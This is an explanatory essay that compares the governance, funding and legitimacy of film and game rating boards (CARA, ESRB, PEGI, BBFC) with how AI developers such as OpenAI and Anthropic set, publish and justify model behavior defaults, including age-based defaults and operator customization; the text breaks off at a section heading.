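# Film and Game Rating Boards as a Model for Setting AI Behavior Defaults

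## The four rating boards and what an AI default is

A rating board assigns films or games to age categories so that parents, cinemas and shops can tell roughly whom each title suits. In the United States, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) rates films and the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) rates games. Pan European Game Information (PEGI) rates games in most of Europe, and the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films and videos in the United Kingdom. All four make judgments that reasonable people dispute and that no measurement can settle, such as whether a 12-year-old should watch a knife fight. Many parents who disagree with some of the ratings still use them.

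Companies that train AI models face similar questions. When a person asks a chatbot for a horror story without saying how bloody it should be, the model has to pick a level of gore. A model's default is what it does when the user hasn't specified, and somebody at the company has chosen that default or at least had the chance to. The rating boards have spent decades turning such judgments into decisions that affect much of the public. Whether AI developers can borrow anything from them depends on who decides, what the boards publish, who can appeal and how much the industry influences the outcome.

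### How the boards came about

The American film ratings replaced a system of censorship that the film industry had imposed on itself. The MPAA, the studios' trade association, tells this history from its own side in *“G” Is for Golden* (2018); it has been called the Motion Picture Association (MPA) since 2019. In the early twentieth century, states and cities ran their own censorship boards, which objected to different things. Pennsylvania's board disliked any reference to pregnancy. Chicago's board, run by the police, once banned an educational film that demonstrated the tango. To prevent government interference, the studio heads chose William Hays, an official of the Harding administration, to form a trade association in 1922. The association adopted the Motion Picture Production Code, known as the Hays Code, in 1930. From 1934 it required every member's film to obtain a certificate before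 release, with a $25,000 fine for violations. Early versions of the Code forbade the depiction of interracial relationships. Its chief enforcer, Joseph Breen, used a rule against offending other countries to shut down several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War.

*Some Like It Hot* broke many of the Code's rules and was still one of the biggest earners of 1959. Jack Valenti, who became head of the association in 1966, was soon in a heated negotiation over whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could use the word "screw". In November 1968, in partnership with the cinema owners' trade association, he replaced the Code with four ratings: G, M, R and X. The industry has since told parents what is in a film instead of telling filmmakers what to leave out. Charles Rivkin, a later head of the association, writes in the same history that Valenti acted amid calls for censorship and the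 prospect of government intervention, so from the start the ratings protected the studios as well as serving parents.

There are now five categories. G admits everyone, PG suggests parental guidance, and PG-13 cautions parents more strongly. R admits under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian, and NC-17 admits nobody aged 17 or under. The association added PG-13 in 1984, after *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* showed the need for a rating between PG and R. It replaced X with NC-17 in 1990 because the pornography business had taken over the X rating. Every rating above G comes with a content descriptor, a short phrase describing the kind of content that led to the rating.

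CARA is a division of the Motion Picture Association. Under the association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), its chairman appoints the head of CARA with the agreement of the president of the cinema owners' trade group. CARA supports itself with fees based on the film's production cost and the submitting company's yearly distribution income. Association members must submit every film they intend for American cinemas. Anyone else may choose whether to submit a film, and may turn down the rating and release the film without one. The raters, who are all parents, try to give each film the rating that most American parents would think right.

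The ESRB also began under threat of legislation. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on violence in video games, with *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap* as the main examples, and warned the industry that Congress would act if publishers did not create their own rating system. The publishers' trade association, now called the Entertainment Software Association, founded the ESRB the following year. The ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not mention the senators and credits the system's design to child development experts, a study of other rating systems and nationwide research with parents, who wanted age categories and brief, impartial information about content.

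An ESRB rating has three parts: a category, running from E for Everyone through E10+, Teen and Mature to Adults Only; content descriptors; and "interactive elements", which tell buyers about features such as in-game purchases or contact with other players. No federal law requires a publisher to get a rating, but all the console makers do, as do some large retailers and online stores, so publishers of console games have little choice. For boxed games, at least three trained raters review the content, without playing the whole game, and agree on a rating. Games that exist only online are rated through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which uses the publisher's answers to a single questionnaire to produce ratings for many countries at once.

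National systems for rating games once differed across Europe, so a publisher selling the same disc in several countries needed several ratings. PEGI replaced most of these systems in 2003. The industry's European trade association, now called Video Games Europe, set it up, and a non-profit company, PEGI s.a., runs it on fees from publishers. Separate administrators issue the ratings. PEGI (2026) lists five age categories, which start at 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18, and eight content descriptors. Germany keeps its own board, the USK, and neither Apple's iOS store nor the PC games store Steam uses PEGI. By PEGI's count, mobile stores hold several hundred thousand games, many of them continually updated, and platforms for user-made games hold several million, far more than any panel of raters could review. Stores that use the IARC questionnaire rely on it to rate these games instead.

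PEGI has also widened what a rating covers. Its older criteria concern what a game depicts, such as violence, bad language, sex or gambling. Since June 1, 2026, it has also rated newly submitted games on how they treat players, including whether they sell random items for money, whether they make time-limited offers, whether players lose what they have earned if they stay away, and whether strangers can talk to each other without restriction. One new criterion is whether the game's controls have spending off by default. A European rating can therefore already depend partly on a default and on how a product treats its user, which are both closer to the questions a chatbot raises than anything in a film rating.

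The BBFC is the oldest of the four. British film companies founded it in 1912 as the British Board of Film Censors because the local councils that licensed cinemas had begun to make their own decisions about films, and the companies wanted one decision for the whole country. Councils can still overrule the board on what a cinema may show, but they nearly always follow it. The Video Recordings Act 1984 gave this private, industry-founded body a statutory role by making it an offence to supply most video recordings without its classification. Parliament passed the Act during a press campaign against "video nasties", violent horror films on cassette that children could watch at home. Around the same time, the board changed "Censors" to "Classification" in its name.

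The BBFC is a non-profit company, independent of both government and the film companies, and is funded by the fees it charges for classifying their work. Its categories are U, PG, 12A (12 on disc), 15, 18 and R18, which is for pornography in licensed premises. BBFC (2026) reports 1,315 feature films for cinema release in 2025, the most in the board's history. Of cinema submissions, 45% received a 15, 35% a 12A and only 4% an 18. The board also handled 4,373 submissions for DVD and Blu-ray.

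For streaming, where the Act does not apply, the BBFC works through voluntary agreements with 27 licensees. Some of these agreements allow self-rating, in which the platform rates its own content under a board's rules. Netflix has rated its British catalogue to BBFC guidelines for more than five years. Prime Video moved to the same arrangement in July 2025 after a twelve-month pilot, with the BBFC training its staff and auditing its decisions. For the British launch of HBO Max in March 2026, the BBFC's own compliance officers rated the entire catalogue in six months, using a purpose-built AI tool that marked violence, nudity or strong language for them to check. The officers made every final decision. The board estimates that the job would have taken one officer about 1,570 working days without the tool.

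| Board | Owner | Funding | Legal force | Who assigns ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body | Fees from producers and distributors | None; the association's members commit themselves to submit | Raters who are parents, after watching the finished film |
| ESRB | Non-profit body that the US games industry founded | Fees from publishers | None; console makers and some retailers demand a rating | Three or more trained raters for boxed games; the IARC questionnaire for online-only games |
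| PEGI | PEGI s.a., a non-profit company that the European games industry set up | Fees from publishers | Varies by country; voluntary in many | Separate administrators; the IARC questionnaire for many digital games |
| BBFC | Independent non-profit company | Fees from distributors and platforms | Statutory for most videos on disc; advice to councils for cinema; voluntary for streaming | BBFC compliance officers; the platform itself where it has a self-rating agreement |

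The four boards hardly differ in how they are funded. Even the BBFC, which has the backing of an Act of Parliament, gets its income from the companies whose work it judges. Industry also founded all four, in both American cases while lawmakers were threatening to do the job instead. An AI company that writes its own rules while governments consider writing them is in a similar position to the film studios of 1968. The boards differ more in how independent the judging is from the industry. CARA is part of the studios' association, which says its members take no part in individual ratings, whereas the BBFC belongs to no trade association.

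### What counts as a default

A default can be based on a rating board's standard. British mobile networks block adult material on a phone until the customer proves they are an adult, and they use the BBFC's standard for an 18 rating to decide what to block. The block applies without the customer asking for it, and any adult can have it lifted.

An AI default is, similarly, how an AI system behaves when neither the business deploying it nor the user has changed the setting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. A hard limit, which OpenAI calls a hard rule, is a behavior that no business or user can switch on or off. Most hard rules prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority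 among instructions. For example, OpenAI says the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, regardless of any other instructions. The model avoids abuse only by default, so it should generally comply when a user asks to be mocked.

Parents can override some American film ratings but not others. A 15-year-old can see an R-rated film in the cinema if a parent comes too, but can't see an NC-17 film there even with a parent.

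Like a rating, an AI default reflects a judgment about what suits whom, but it also changes the content itself. A parent who finds a PG-13 too strict can ignore it, and the film stays the same. When a model by default writes a fight without blood, the bloodier version does not exist until somebody asks for it, and a reader may never learn that it was available. In this respect a default resembles the Hays Code more than the ratings that replaced it. However, a chatbot user can often lift a default with one sentence, whereas a filmmaker in 1940 had to bargain with Breen's office.

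A setting the user has chosen also differs from a default. A user who writes "always answer in French" in the preferences menu is responsible for the model's French. Users who never open the menu have not made a choice, so their general acquiescence in a default should not be read as a vote for it. This is one reason it matters who sets defaults. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because models also infer what people want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its rules added guidance on how past conversations, stored memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of the user's preferences. A model that has learned from earlier chats that a user writes crime novels may depart from its default without any instruction.

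### Developer, operator and user

Three parties can shape what a model does. The developer is the company that trains it. The operator is the business that builds a product on it, usually by giving the model standing instructions that the public does not see. The user is the person who talks to the product. "Operator" is Anthropic's term; OpenAI calls that business the "developer", which makes its documents easy to misread. Each party works within the limits set by the one before it. In OpenAI's account, as Newsroom America summarizes it, the company sets the rules and trains models to follow them, businesses direct their applications within those rules, and users direct the model's work subject to both. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does by both operating ChatGPT and developing the model it runs on.

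Suppose a user asks an AI model for a scene in which a soldier dies of a stomach wound, and gives no other instructions. In a general assistant with no instructions from an operator, a sensible default would be to write the scene seriously, with pain, fear and some blood, but without anatomical detail. The user can then ask for more or less. Now suppose the same model runs in a tutoring product for nine-year-olds, and the operator has told it to stick to schoolwork and avoid anything frightening. A child who makes the same request gets a gentle version or a suggestion to return to the history lesson, and cannot change this because the operator doesn't allow it. Another operator sells a writing tool to novelists and has told the model that its users are adults working on war and crime fiction. There the model writes the scene in full detail the first time, and a novelist who prefers restraint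 can ask for it.

The developer trained one model, which wrote three different scenes in response to the same words from a user. Only the general assistant's scene is the developer's default. The operators of the tutor and the novelist's tool replaced that default with their own starting points, which look just like defaults to the child or the novelist, who may not know that an operator exists. The hard limit is the same in all three products. If the soldier is a sapper and the user wants working instructions for the explosive, the model should refuse, even if the request is for a story.

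A rating board has no equivalent of the operator. CARA rates one finished version of a film, and the distributor cannot use that rating for a different cut. An AI developer, by contrast, sets a default knowing that thousands of businesses will adjust it for audiences the developer will never meet.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Some AI developers publish a behavior document, which states how their models should behave. The two most prominent are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude.

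OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times since. It announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The document is meant more for people than for models. OpenAI's staff use it to debate what a model should do, and outsiders can use it to tell whether a surprising answer was a fault or intended. It is also partly a target, because OpenAI tries to describe behavior up to about three months ahead of what its models do. The company concedes that training sometimes lags behind the text or teaches something inconsistent with it. CARA, for comparison, issues a rating only after its raters have seen the completed film.

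OpenAI says any employee can comment on the text or propose changes. Dozens of people have written parts of it. The company also collects public comments and credits many changes to them, but only its staff approve the final version, including people from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments.

Each policy in the Spec has a level of authority that determines who can change it. The root and system levels are at the top and hold the hard limits. Two grades of default rank below operator and user instructions. Only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity. Hints can override guideline-level defaults, such as tone, so a user who writes in slang may get slang back. OpenAI made the user-level defaults stricter so that a change in the model's factual stance would be visible to the person who asked for it. For example,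 a user can get a one-sided case for a policy, but has to request it.

This scheme has been stable. The superseded text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already separated root-level rules from user-level and guideline-level defaults. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor and found the order of authority fundamentally the same. Individual policies do move between levels, though. In October OpenAI took the root-level principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions and made it user-level, so on paper users may now override what had been a hard limit. The change may make little practical difference, since users could already authorize side effects, but OpenAI needed no outside consent to make it. In the same revision the company dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious,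 describing this as retiring style guidance, though Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is hardly a matter of style.

Anthropic presents *Claude's Constitution* as a description of its intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and as the final authority with which its other guidance and training should agree. The document is written primarily for Claude, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. It covers the general-access Claude models but not some specialized ones. Its license lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, was the principal author, and many people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models. Another contributor, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discussed how to write such documents in a lecture at Yale Law School, speaking for himself and not for the company (Carlsmith 2026, *Video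 and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

The constitution also separates fixed behavior from adjustable behavior, but it fixes less and has no system of levels to look up. A short list of "hard constraints" covers high-stakes behavior that Claude should never engage in, regardless of instructions. Most of the rest depends on context. Operators can widen or narrow what Claude does within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. When it announced the document, Anthropic acknowledged that firm rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It uses them sparingly because they can fail in unforeseen situations, and it wants Claude to apply broad principles to new cases.

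OpenAI responds in the March 2026 essay that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the boundaries lie, such as which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all such decisions. The comparison with rating boards makes this a strong point. CARA's published rule that a second use of one of the harsher sexual expletives normally earns a film an R is specific enough for a parent to dispute. A novelist who thinks a model is too squeamish has less to dispute if the only written rule is to use good judgment. But CARA also allows for discretion, since its raters can keep such a film at PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept the word in its context. Every system of this kind combines rules and discretion, and OpenAI's October revision gives more room to discretion than before by emphasizing values and sound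 judgment in unfamiliar situations. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the contrast with Anthropic has, if anything, widened, because the Spec remains a set of principles and rules for action while the constitution emphasizes character.

### A default that depends on age

Neither document would look much like a film rating if every user got the same defaults. ChatGPT's defaults have differed between users since August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. Users get this version without asking for it if they state an age in that range or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

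Inside it, the model treats self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content more cautiously. It should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds users to take breaks, and when someone seems to be trying to avoid doing an assignment, it can steer them toward a study mode that works through the problem in steps. Parents who link their account to the teenager's can set quiet hours, manage selected settings and receive notifications in certain high-risk situations. Either the parents or the teenager can also choose hours when study mode is on from the start. If a parent chooses them, study mode is a default from the teenager's point of view.

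OpenAI describes the protections as part of the default experience, meaning that they apply without anyone requesting them. In its March 2026 essay, however, it had listed the under-18 principles next to its hard rules, as safeguards it adds for younger users. An adult can ask for a bloodier battle scene, but a 16-year-old may be unable to change the same default. Film ratings work in a similar way, since an adult can walk into an R-rated film but a 16-year-old can't enter alone. A parent can get the 16-year-old in by buying a ticket for each of them, whereas ChatGPT gives parents control over only some settings.

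OpenAI also draws only one age line, at 18. CARA distinguishes films that call for caution under 13 from films that restrict under-17s, and PEGI has steps at 12 and 16, but OpenAI groups 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds. A chatbot could in principle make finer distinctions than any cinema because it can adapt each answer, but a published standard with a single threshold gives parents little idea of how the answers differ between those ages.

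Age-based defaults require some way of telling who is young. A cinema employee can look at a customer and ask for identification. OpenAI relies on the age users give, on age verification where it has taken place, and on prediction. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes the company's admission that its automated systems can make mistakes. An adult novelist mistaken for a teenager would get the teenager's battle scene, but it is more troubling when a minor is treated as an adult. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that registration is optional and that nobody checks the age a user types in, so the safeguards miss some of the minors they are meant to protect. The rules for a 15-year-old also differ between companies, much as a film once faced different censors in different American states. Anthropic requires an account and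 disables those it believes belong to minors. Google has safeguards for registered users under 18 but lets people use its Gemini chatbot without an account. Character.AI, where users converse with invented characters, has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since 2025.

Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University whom Koh interviewed, would instead make the youth filters the default for all users. Nobody would then have to guess a child's age to protect the child. The drawback is that adults would start with a setting designed for younger users and would have to ask for the filters to be lifted, if that were possible at all.

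## What legitimacy means for a rating and for a default

Under Zhang's proposal, an adult novelist would find a chatbot set up for a teenager. The novelist might think the setting is wrong but put up with it, as many parents do with a film rating they consider too strict. Or the novelist might object that the company had no right to decide. That objection is about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when who made it and how they made it give people reason to accept it even if they disagree.

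*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to make rules and seek compliance with them, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally have no power to coerce, so it sets a weaker standard for legitimacy than philosophers usually set for a state. People must have a reason to follow the rules, or at least not to obstruct them, that holds whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason. The weaker standard suits rating boards because most of them have little or no legal power over anyone.

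### Lawful, popular or correct, but not legitimate

A default can be lawful without being legitimate. A developer may lawfully train its model to refuse, by default, to write any story in which a couple divorces, but users who object would have no reason to accept this except that the company owns the model. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about treaties: governments that abuse their own citizens can validly sign one, but it is hard to see how their consent makes the resulting institution legitimate. Legitimacy doesn't require legal force either, since American cinemas and parents use CARA's ratings even though no law requires them to.

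A rating can also be popular without being legitimate. Suppose a studio secretly paid a board's raters to give its film a PG, and parents who saw the film agreed with the rating. The rating would be popular, but parents who learned of the payment would no longer think they should defer to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. The political theorist David Beetham objected that power is legitimate only if it is justifiable in terms of people's beliefs. The bribed rating fails Beetham's test because it violates the parents' own beliefs about fairness.

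A criminal trial is the usual example of legitimacy without correctness. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on the ethics of digital health, points out that people can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial even if they think the verdict is wrong. A correct rating can also lack legitimacy. If a rater picked the right category by tossing a coin, nobody would have reason to respect the rating.

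Buchanan and Keohane set the standard of legitimacy below that of justice because people disagree about what justice requires. If people supported only institutions they thought fully just, they could never support the same ones. Calling an institution legitimate but flawed implies that critics should try to reform it instead of rejecting it. A parent can think CARA too lenient about violence and still want CARA to exist.

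Many defaults raise no question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of which side of the road to drive on, where people need a common rule but hardly care which. A model's default date format is similar, but people disagree on moral grounds about how much blood a battle scene should show.

### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf built an influential account of legitimacy on Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) argues that a legitimating argument has to establish a moral duty to obey binding decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. The argument can rest on input, meaning that people should comply because the decision came from their own expressed preferences, or on output, meaning that they should comply because it serves their common interest,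 usually by solving a problem they couldn't solve individually. Output also covers protection against abuse, such as individual rights and independent courts.

Film ratings have a good claim to legitimacy based on their results, since no parent can watch every film before a child does. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally justified if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by working things out alone (his view is summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A parent who wants to keep frightening films from a six-year-old will usually do better by checking the rating than by guessing from the poster.

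Legitimacy also depends on what happens between input and output, which Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls "throughput". This covers whether the process works, whether officials answer for their decisions, whether the public can see how they reached them, and whether affected groups get a hearing. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for low participation, and high participation for mediocre results, but good procedure makes up for neither. Schmidt also argues that biased, corrupt or incompetent procedure damages people's confidence in the whole system, however good the results. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add that the parts of good procedure can work against each other. For example, greater transparency may reveal how few groups had a say.

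If Schmidt is right, an AI developer can't make up for a default that serves users badly by publishing a careful explanation of it. But it could lose the public's confidence in a good default if users found out that the sales department had chosen it. Developers currently rely mostly on output. The public comments OpenAI collects on the Model Spec are a weak form of input, because only OpenAI's staff approve the text.

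Stronger public input into a chatbot's defaults would be hard to arrange. Scharpf argues that majority rule presupposes a public whose members see themselves as a group, so that the minority can trust the majority to consider its welfare. CARA can at least point to American parents as its public. A chatbot's users live in many countries and have little in common besides the product, so it is unclear whose majority should set the default.

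### Accountability for reasonableness

Health care offers a closer parallel to AI than national government does, because private companies make many of the decisions. No health system can pay for every treatment. In the United States, both public agencies and private insurers decide which new drugs and procedures to fund, and Daniels (2000) observes in *Accountability for reasonableness* that patients and doctors often suspect these agencies and insurers of caring only about money. Some countries set up national commissions to write principles for these choices, but the principles proved too general and unclear to be much use in practice. A behavior document that lists values such as honesty and care could likewise be too general and unclear to help with a disputed case.

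Daniels, a philosopher, and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that people who can't agree on principles may still agree on a fair process. In an update also titled *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) set four conditions for one:

1. Publicity: the decision maker is fully open about the grounds for its decisions.
2. Relevance: the decisions rest on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant.
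3. Revision and appeal: the decision maker can revise decisions in light of new evidence and arguments, and people have a way to challenge them.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the other conditions hold.

A study of a Ugandan hospital, *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, elaborates on two of these. Relevance depends on whether "fair-minded" people would agree, meaning people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Enforcement can come from voluntary or public regulation.

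To satisfy the publicity condition, a developer whose model keeps battle scenes fairly restrained by default would have to say that the default exists and why. The reason "readers who didn't ask for gore may find it distressing" would pass the test of relevance, and "an advertiser complained" probably wouldn't. A novelist who thought the default too timid would need somewhere to complain, and the developer would have to be willing to change the default if the complaint was good. Enforcement would require someone to check that the published reason was the real one and that complaints got an answer. Developers can meet the publicity condition by writing a document, but they have to give up some control to meet the enforcement condition.

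The Ugandan study acknowledges that the relevance condition narrows disagreement without ending it. Two fair-minded people can agree that a reader's distress and a novelist's freedom both matter and still weigh them differently. Somebody then has to decide, and the four conditions don't specify who. *Who decides who goes first?* argues that the choice of decision-maker can itself strengthen or weaken a decision's fairness and legitimacy. A committee's makeup can matter too. Daniels cites research on two committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

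It is also unclear whether meeting the conditions makes people more accepting. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan to study the bodies that bought local health care in England, notes that Daniels and Sabin's claims are normative. They concern what a fair process requires, and people might not recognize that a process is fair.

A developer that publishes its reasons, hears appeals and accepts outside checks could satisfy all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions without ever asking the public what it wants. On Scharpf's account, that developer would have almost no input legitimacy and would have to rely on its results. If public participation is essential, the most important feature to copy from the boards may be CARA's use of parents as raters; otherwise, published reasons and appeals matter more.

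### What parents tell pollsters

All the survey evidence that parents accept ratings comes from bodies with an interest in a good result. The most detailed is the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), which CARA commissioned from the polling firm PSB Insights. In November 2025 PSB surveyed 1,502 American parents of children aged 5 to 16, in families where both parent and child had watched a film in the previous six months. Of these, 91% agreed that the ratings are helpful and 83% that they are accurate, though only 36% agreed strongly about accuracy. When considering a film for their child, 96% said they look for the rating.

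The results have barely changed in a decade. Graves, who was running CARA at the time, reported in *Survey Shows 93% of Parents Find Film Ratings Helpful* (2015) that 80% of parents in a Nielsen survey agreed the ratings were accurate. The Motion Picture Association's *91% of American Parents Find Film Ratings Help Make Better Movie Choices* (2023) put the figure at 84%.

Parents who disagreed with a rating mostly wanted it to be stricter. In the 2025 survey, 220 parents had seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating. Of those, 72% said a rating was too soft and 12% said one was too harsh. PSB also described 16 invented films to each parent and asked what rating each film should get. Parents would generally allow a fist fight in a PG film, but they wanted a PG-13 rating if there was blood or constant fighting. CARA says it uses such findings to improve its standards,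 so the survey gives parents a modest say in those standards as well as measuring their opinions.

One result comes close to showing legitimacy in the strict sense. CARA's rules allow a single use of the F-word in a PG-13 film, but only 43% of parents thought a film containing it suitable for PG-13 or a lower category. Most parents therefore disagree with one of CARA's best-known rules, yet most still call its ratings accurate and use them. Parents who accepted the rule despite disagreeing with it would answer this way, but so would parents who had never heard of it, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

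The European figures are less favorable. In June 2026, PEGI presented results from 5,114 parents and guardians in households where children play video games, of whom 79% recognized its age icons. Only the parents who knew the icons, a group PEGI puts at 4,348, were asked about using them. Half of that group said they always follow the ratings when buying games for a child, 25% said they use them but don't always follow them, and 17% said they don't use them. So roughly two in five of all the parents surveyed said they always follow the ratings.

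Unlike the American survey, PEGI's also covered who should decide on restrictions for a child's games. Of the parents surveyed, 52% wanted the final say themselves, 23% were open to an outside body deciding if they could override it, and only 11% would accept a body they couldn't overrule. Parents seem to accept ratings largely as advice, so an AI developer would be wrong to cite the popularity of ratings to justify a setting that parents can't change.

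In Britain, the BBFC reports that 96% of parents find the ratings on Netflix helpful and that 77% have more confidence in them knowing that they follow BBFC standards. The announcement gives no sample size or pollster, but the 77% figure suggests that an outside body's standards make Netflix's ratings of its own catalogue more credible. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2025) describes separate BBFC research on 2,000 British parents who subscribe to a streaming service and have children aged 3 to 16. Of these parents, 73% said they trusted BBFC ratings more than the alternatives.

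These surveys are decent evidence that many parents know the ratings, consult them and find them useful, because the questions are fairly plain and the American results are stable across two polling firms. The surveys are much weaker evidence of legitimacy. The Motion Picture Association's press release for the 2025 survey, *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), mentions trust in its title, but the published questions are about familiarity, helpfulness and accuracy. People can find a weather forecast helpful and accurate without thinking that the forecaster has any authority over them.

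Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, hesitates more generally to put much weight on surveys of trust in institutions, because what people profess is only loosely connected to what they do. Behavior can also mislead, since people may comply out of fear of a penalty. Ratings avoid that problem at home, where nobody punishes a parent for ignoring one, but the surveys rely on parents' own reports of what they do there. The surveys also leave out other people whom ratings affect, including filmmakers who lose part of their audience to an R and 16-year-olds who can't get into the cinema. No survey of users could show whether a board's procedures are fair, and on Schmidt's account unfair procedures could undo the rest of its legitimacy.

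### Why a default needs more justification

A rating informs a parent's choice, and the parent can ignore it at home. A default applies to everyone who doesn't change it, including people who would object if they knew about it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of how defaults affect choices, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices toward it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This is roughly the difference between 37% of people choosing something when they have to opt in and 63% when they have to opt out. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, where several of the researchers worked, preselecting one of two options increases selection of it by about 27% on average.

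The true average is probably smaller. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates any average of published studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that the effect varied widely between studies. All 58 studies predate ChatGPT. AI defaults could be more powerful than the ones studied because they are harder to notice than a ticked box on a form, or less powerful because they are often easier to change.

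The average also doesn't show whether a default matches what people would choose without one, which matters for legitimacy. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ-donation study in which 79% of participants chose to donate when they had to choose with nothing preselected. When donating was the default, 82% did, but when not donating was the default, only 42% did. A default that matches what people choose when asked needs relatively little defense. A developer could check its own default by asking a sample of users to choose a level of gore with nothing preselected, and could publish the result.

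A developer may sometimes have good reason to set a default that most users wouldn't choose, for instance to protect children. It then owes users a better explanation, especially if they can't easily notice or undo the default. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosing the intent behind a default among the features that affect its legitimacy, and raises the question of whether changes like this weaken the default's effect. Some weakening may be acceptable for a contested default, because it would mean that some people who disagreed with it had found out about it and opted out.

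In PEGI's survey, most parents wanted the final say over restrictions, but only 30% said they used game settings or parental tools to control their child's contact with strangers. For many of the rest, whoever chose the game's default settings probably has the final say.

A developer can defend setting a default on the grounds that it can't practically avoid one, whereas a rating board could decline to rate a film. A model asked for a battle scene has to make it more or less bloody, and leaving out blood entirely is also a choice. The model could ask the user each time, but few people would tolerate answering questions before every story. Critics can therefore demand a better default or a better way of choosing it, but they can't reasonably demand that there be no default.

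### The argument for borrowing from the boards

The case for using rating boards as a model for AI defaults depends on three premises:

1. Rating boards settle contested questions of value legitimately.
2. Identifiable features of the boards, such as published standards and appeals, explain why.
3. AI defaults are similar enough to ratings for the same features to work.

If all three are true, a developer that adopted those features would have good grounds to expect its defaults to gain legitimacy too.

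The strongest objection to the claim that rating boards are legitimate is that parents may only find them convenient. Parents can ignore a rating at home, so they give up almost nothing by accepting the system, and the surveys provide little evidence of whether they would defer to it on something that mattered. Filmmakers have the most to lose from a rating, and how they fare depends on the boards' procedures, which a survey of parents can't assess.

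The differences between the boards cast some doubt on the explanation. CARA belongs to the studios' trade association and the BBFC to no one in the industry, yet more than 90% of parents call each board's ratings helpful. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is loose. But if parents are about equally happy with boards that work so differently, the procedures may not be the reason. Parents could accept the ratings because they are familiar, since Weber counted long tradition among the main sources of belief in an authority, or they may simply want a quick label from anybody competent. Schmidt's account suggests the reply that people notice procedure mainly when it goes wrong, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't show the benefit of a good one. Daniels and Sabin's conditions also don't depend on the boards' popularity. If procedure explained none of the parents' satisfaction, developers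 would still have reason to publish their grounds and hear appeals, but they couldn't cite the boards as proof that doing so wins acceptance.

The premise about similarity looks the weakest. A board judges a finished film, whereas a developer sets a default for future conversations that it can't list in advance. Even the rating label can't be freely reused. In March 2026 CARA reported that Meta had agreed to the Motion Picture Association's limits on references to "PG-13" for Instagram's teen accounts. Parents know roughly what PG-13 means because a panel has watched each film that carries it, but no panel can review a teenager's feed or a chatbot's answers before they exist.

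## Who sits on the boards and whom they stand for

The Motion Picture Association requires everyone on the panel that assigns film ratings such as PG-13, including the chair, to be a parent with no other connection to the entertainment industry. The BBFC doesn't require this of its staff, the ESRB has hired raters without children, and PEGI relies on officials and academics. The boards therefore offer parents different reasons to accept their judgment. A board can say that its raters are parents too, that its experts know more about children and media than parents do, or that it has asked what the public wants.

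### Parents at CARA and trained raters at the ESRB

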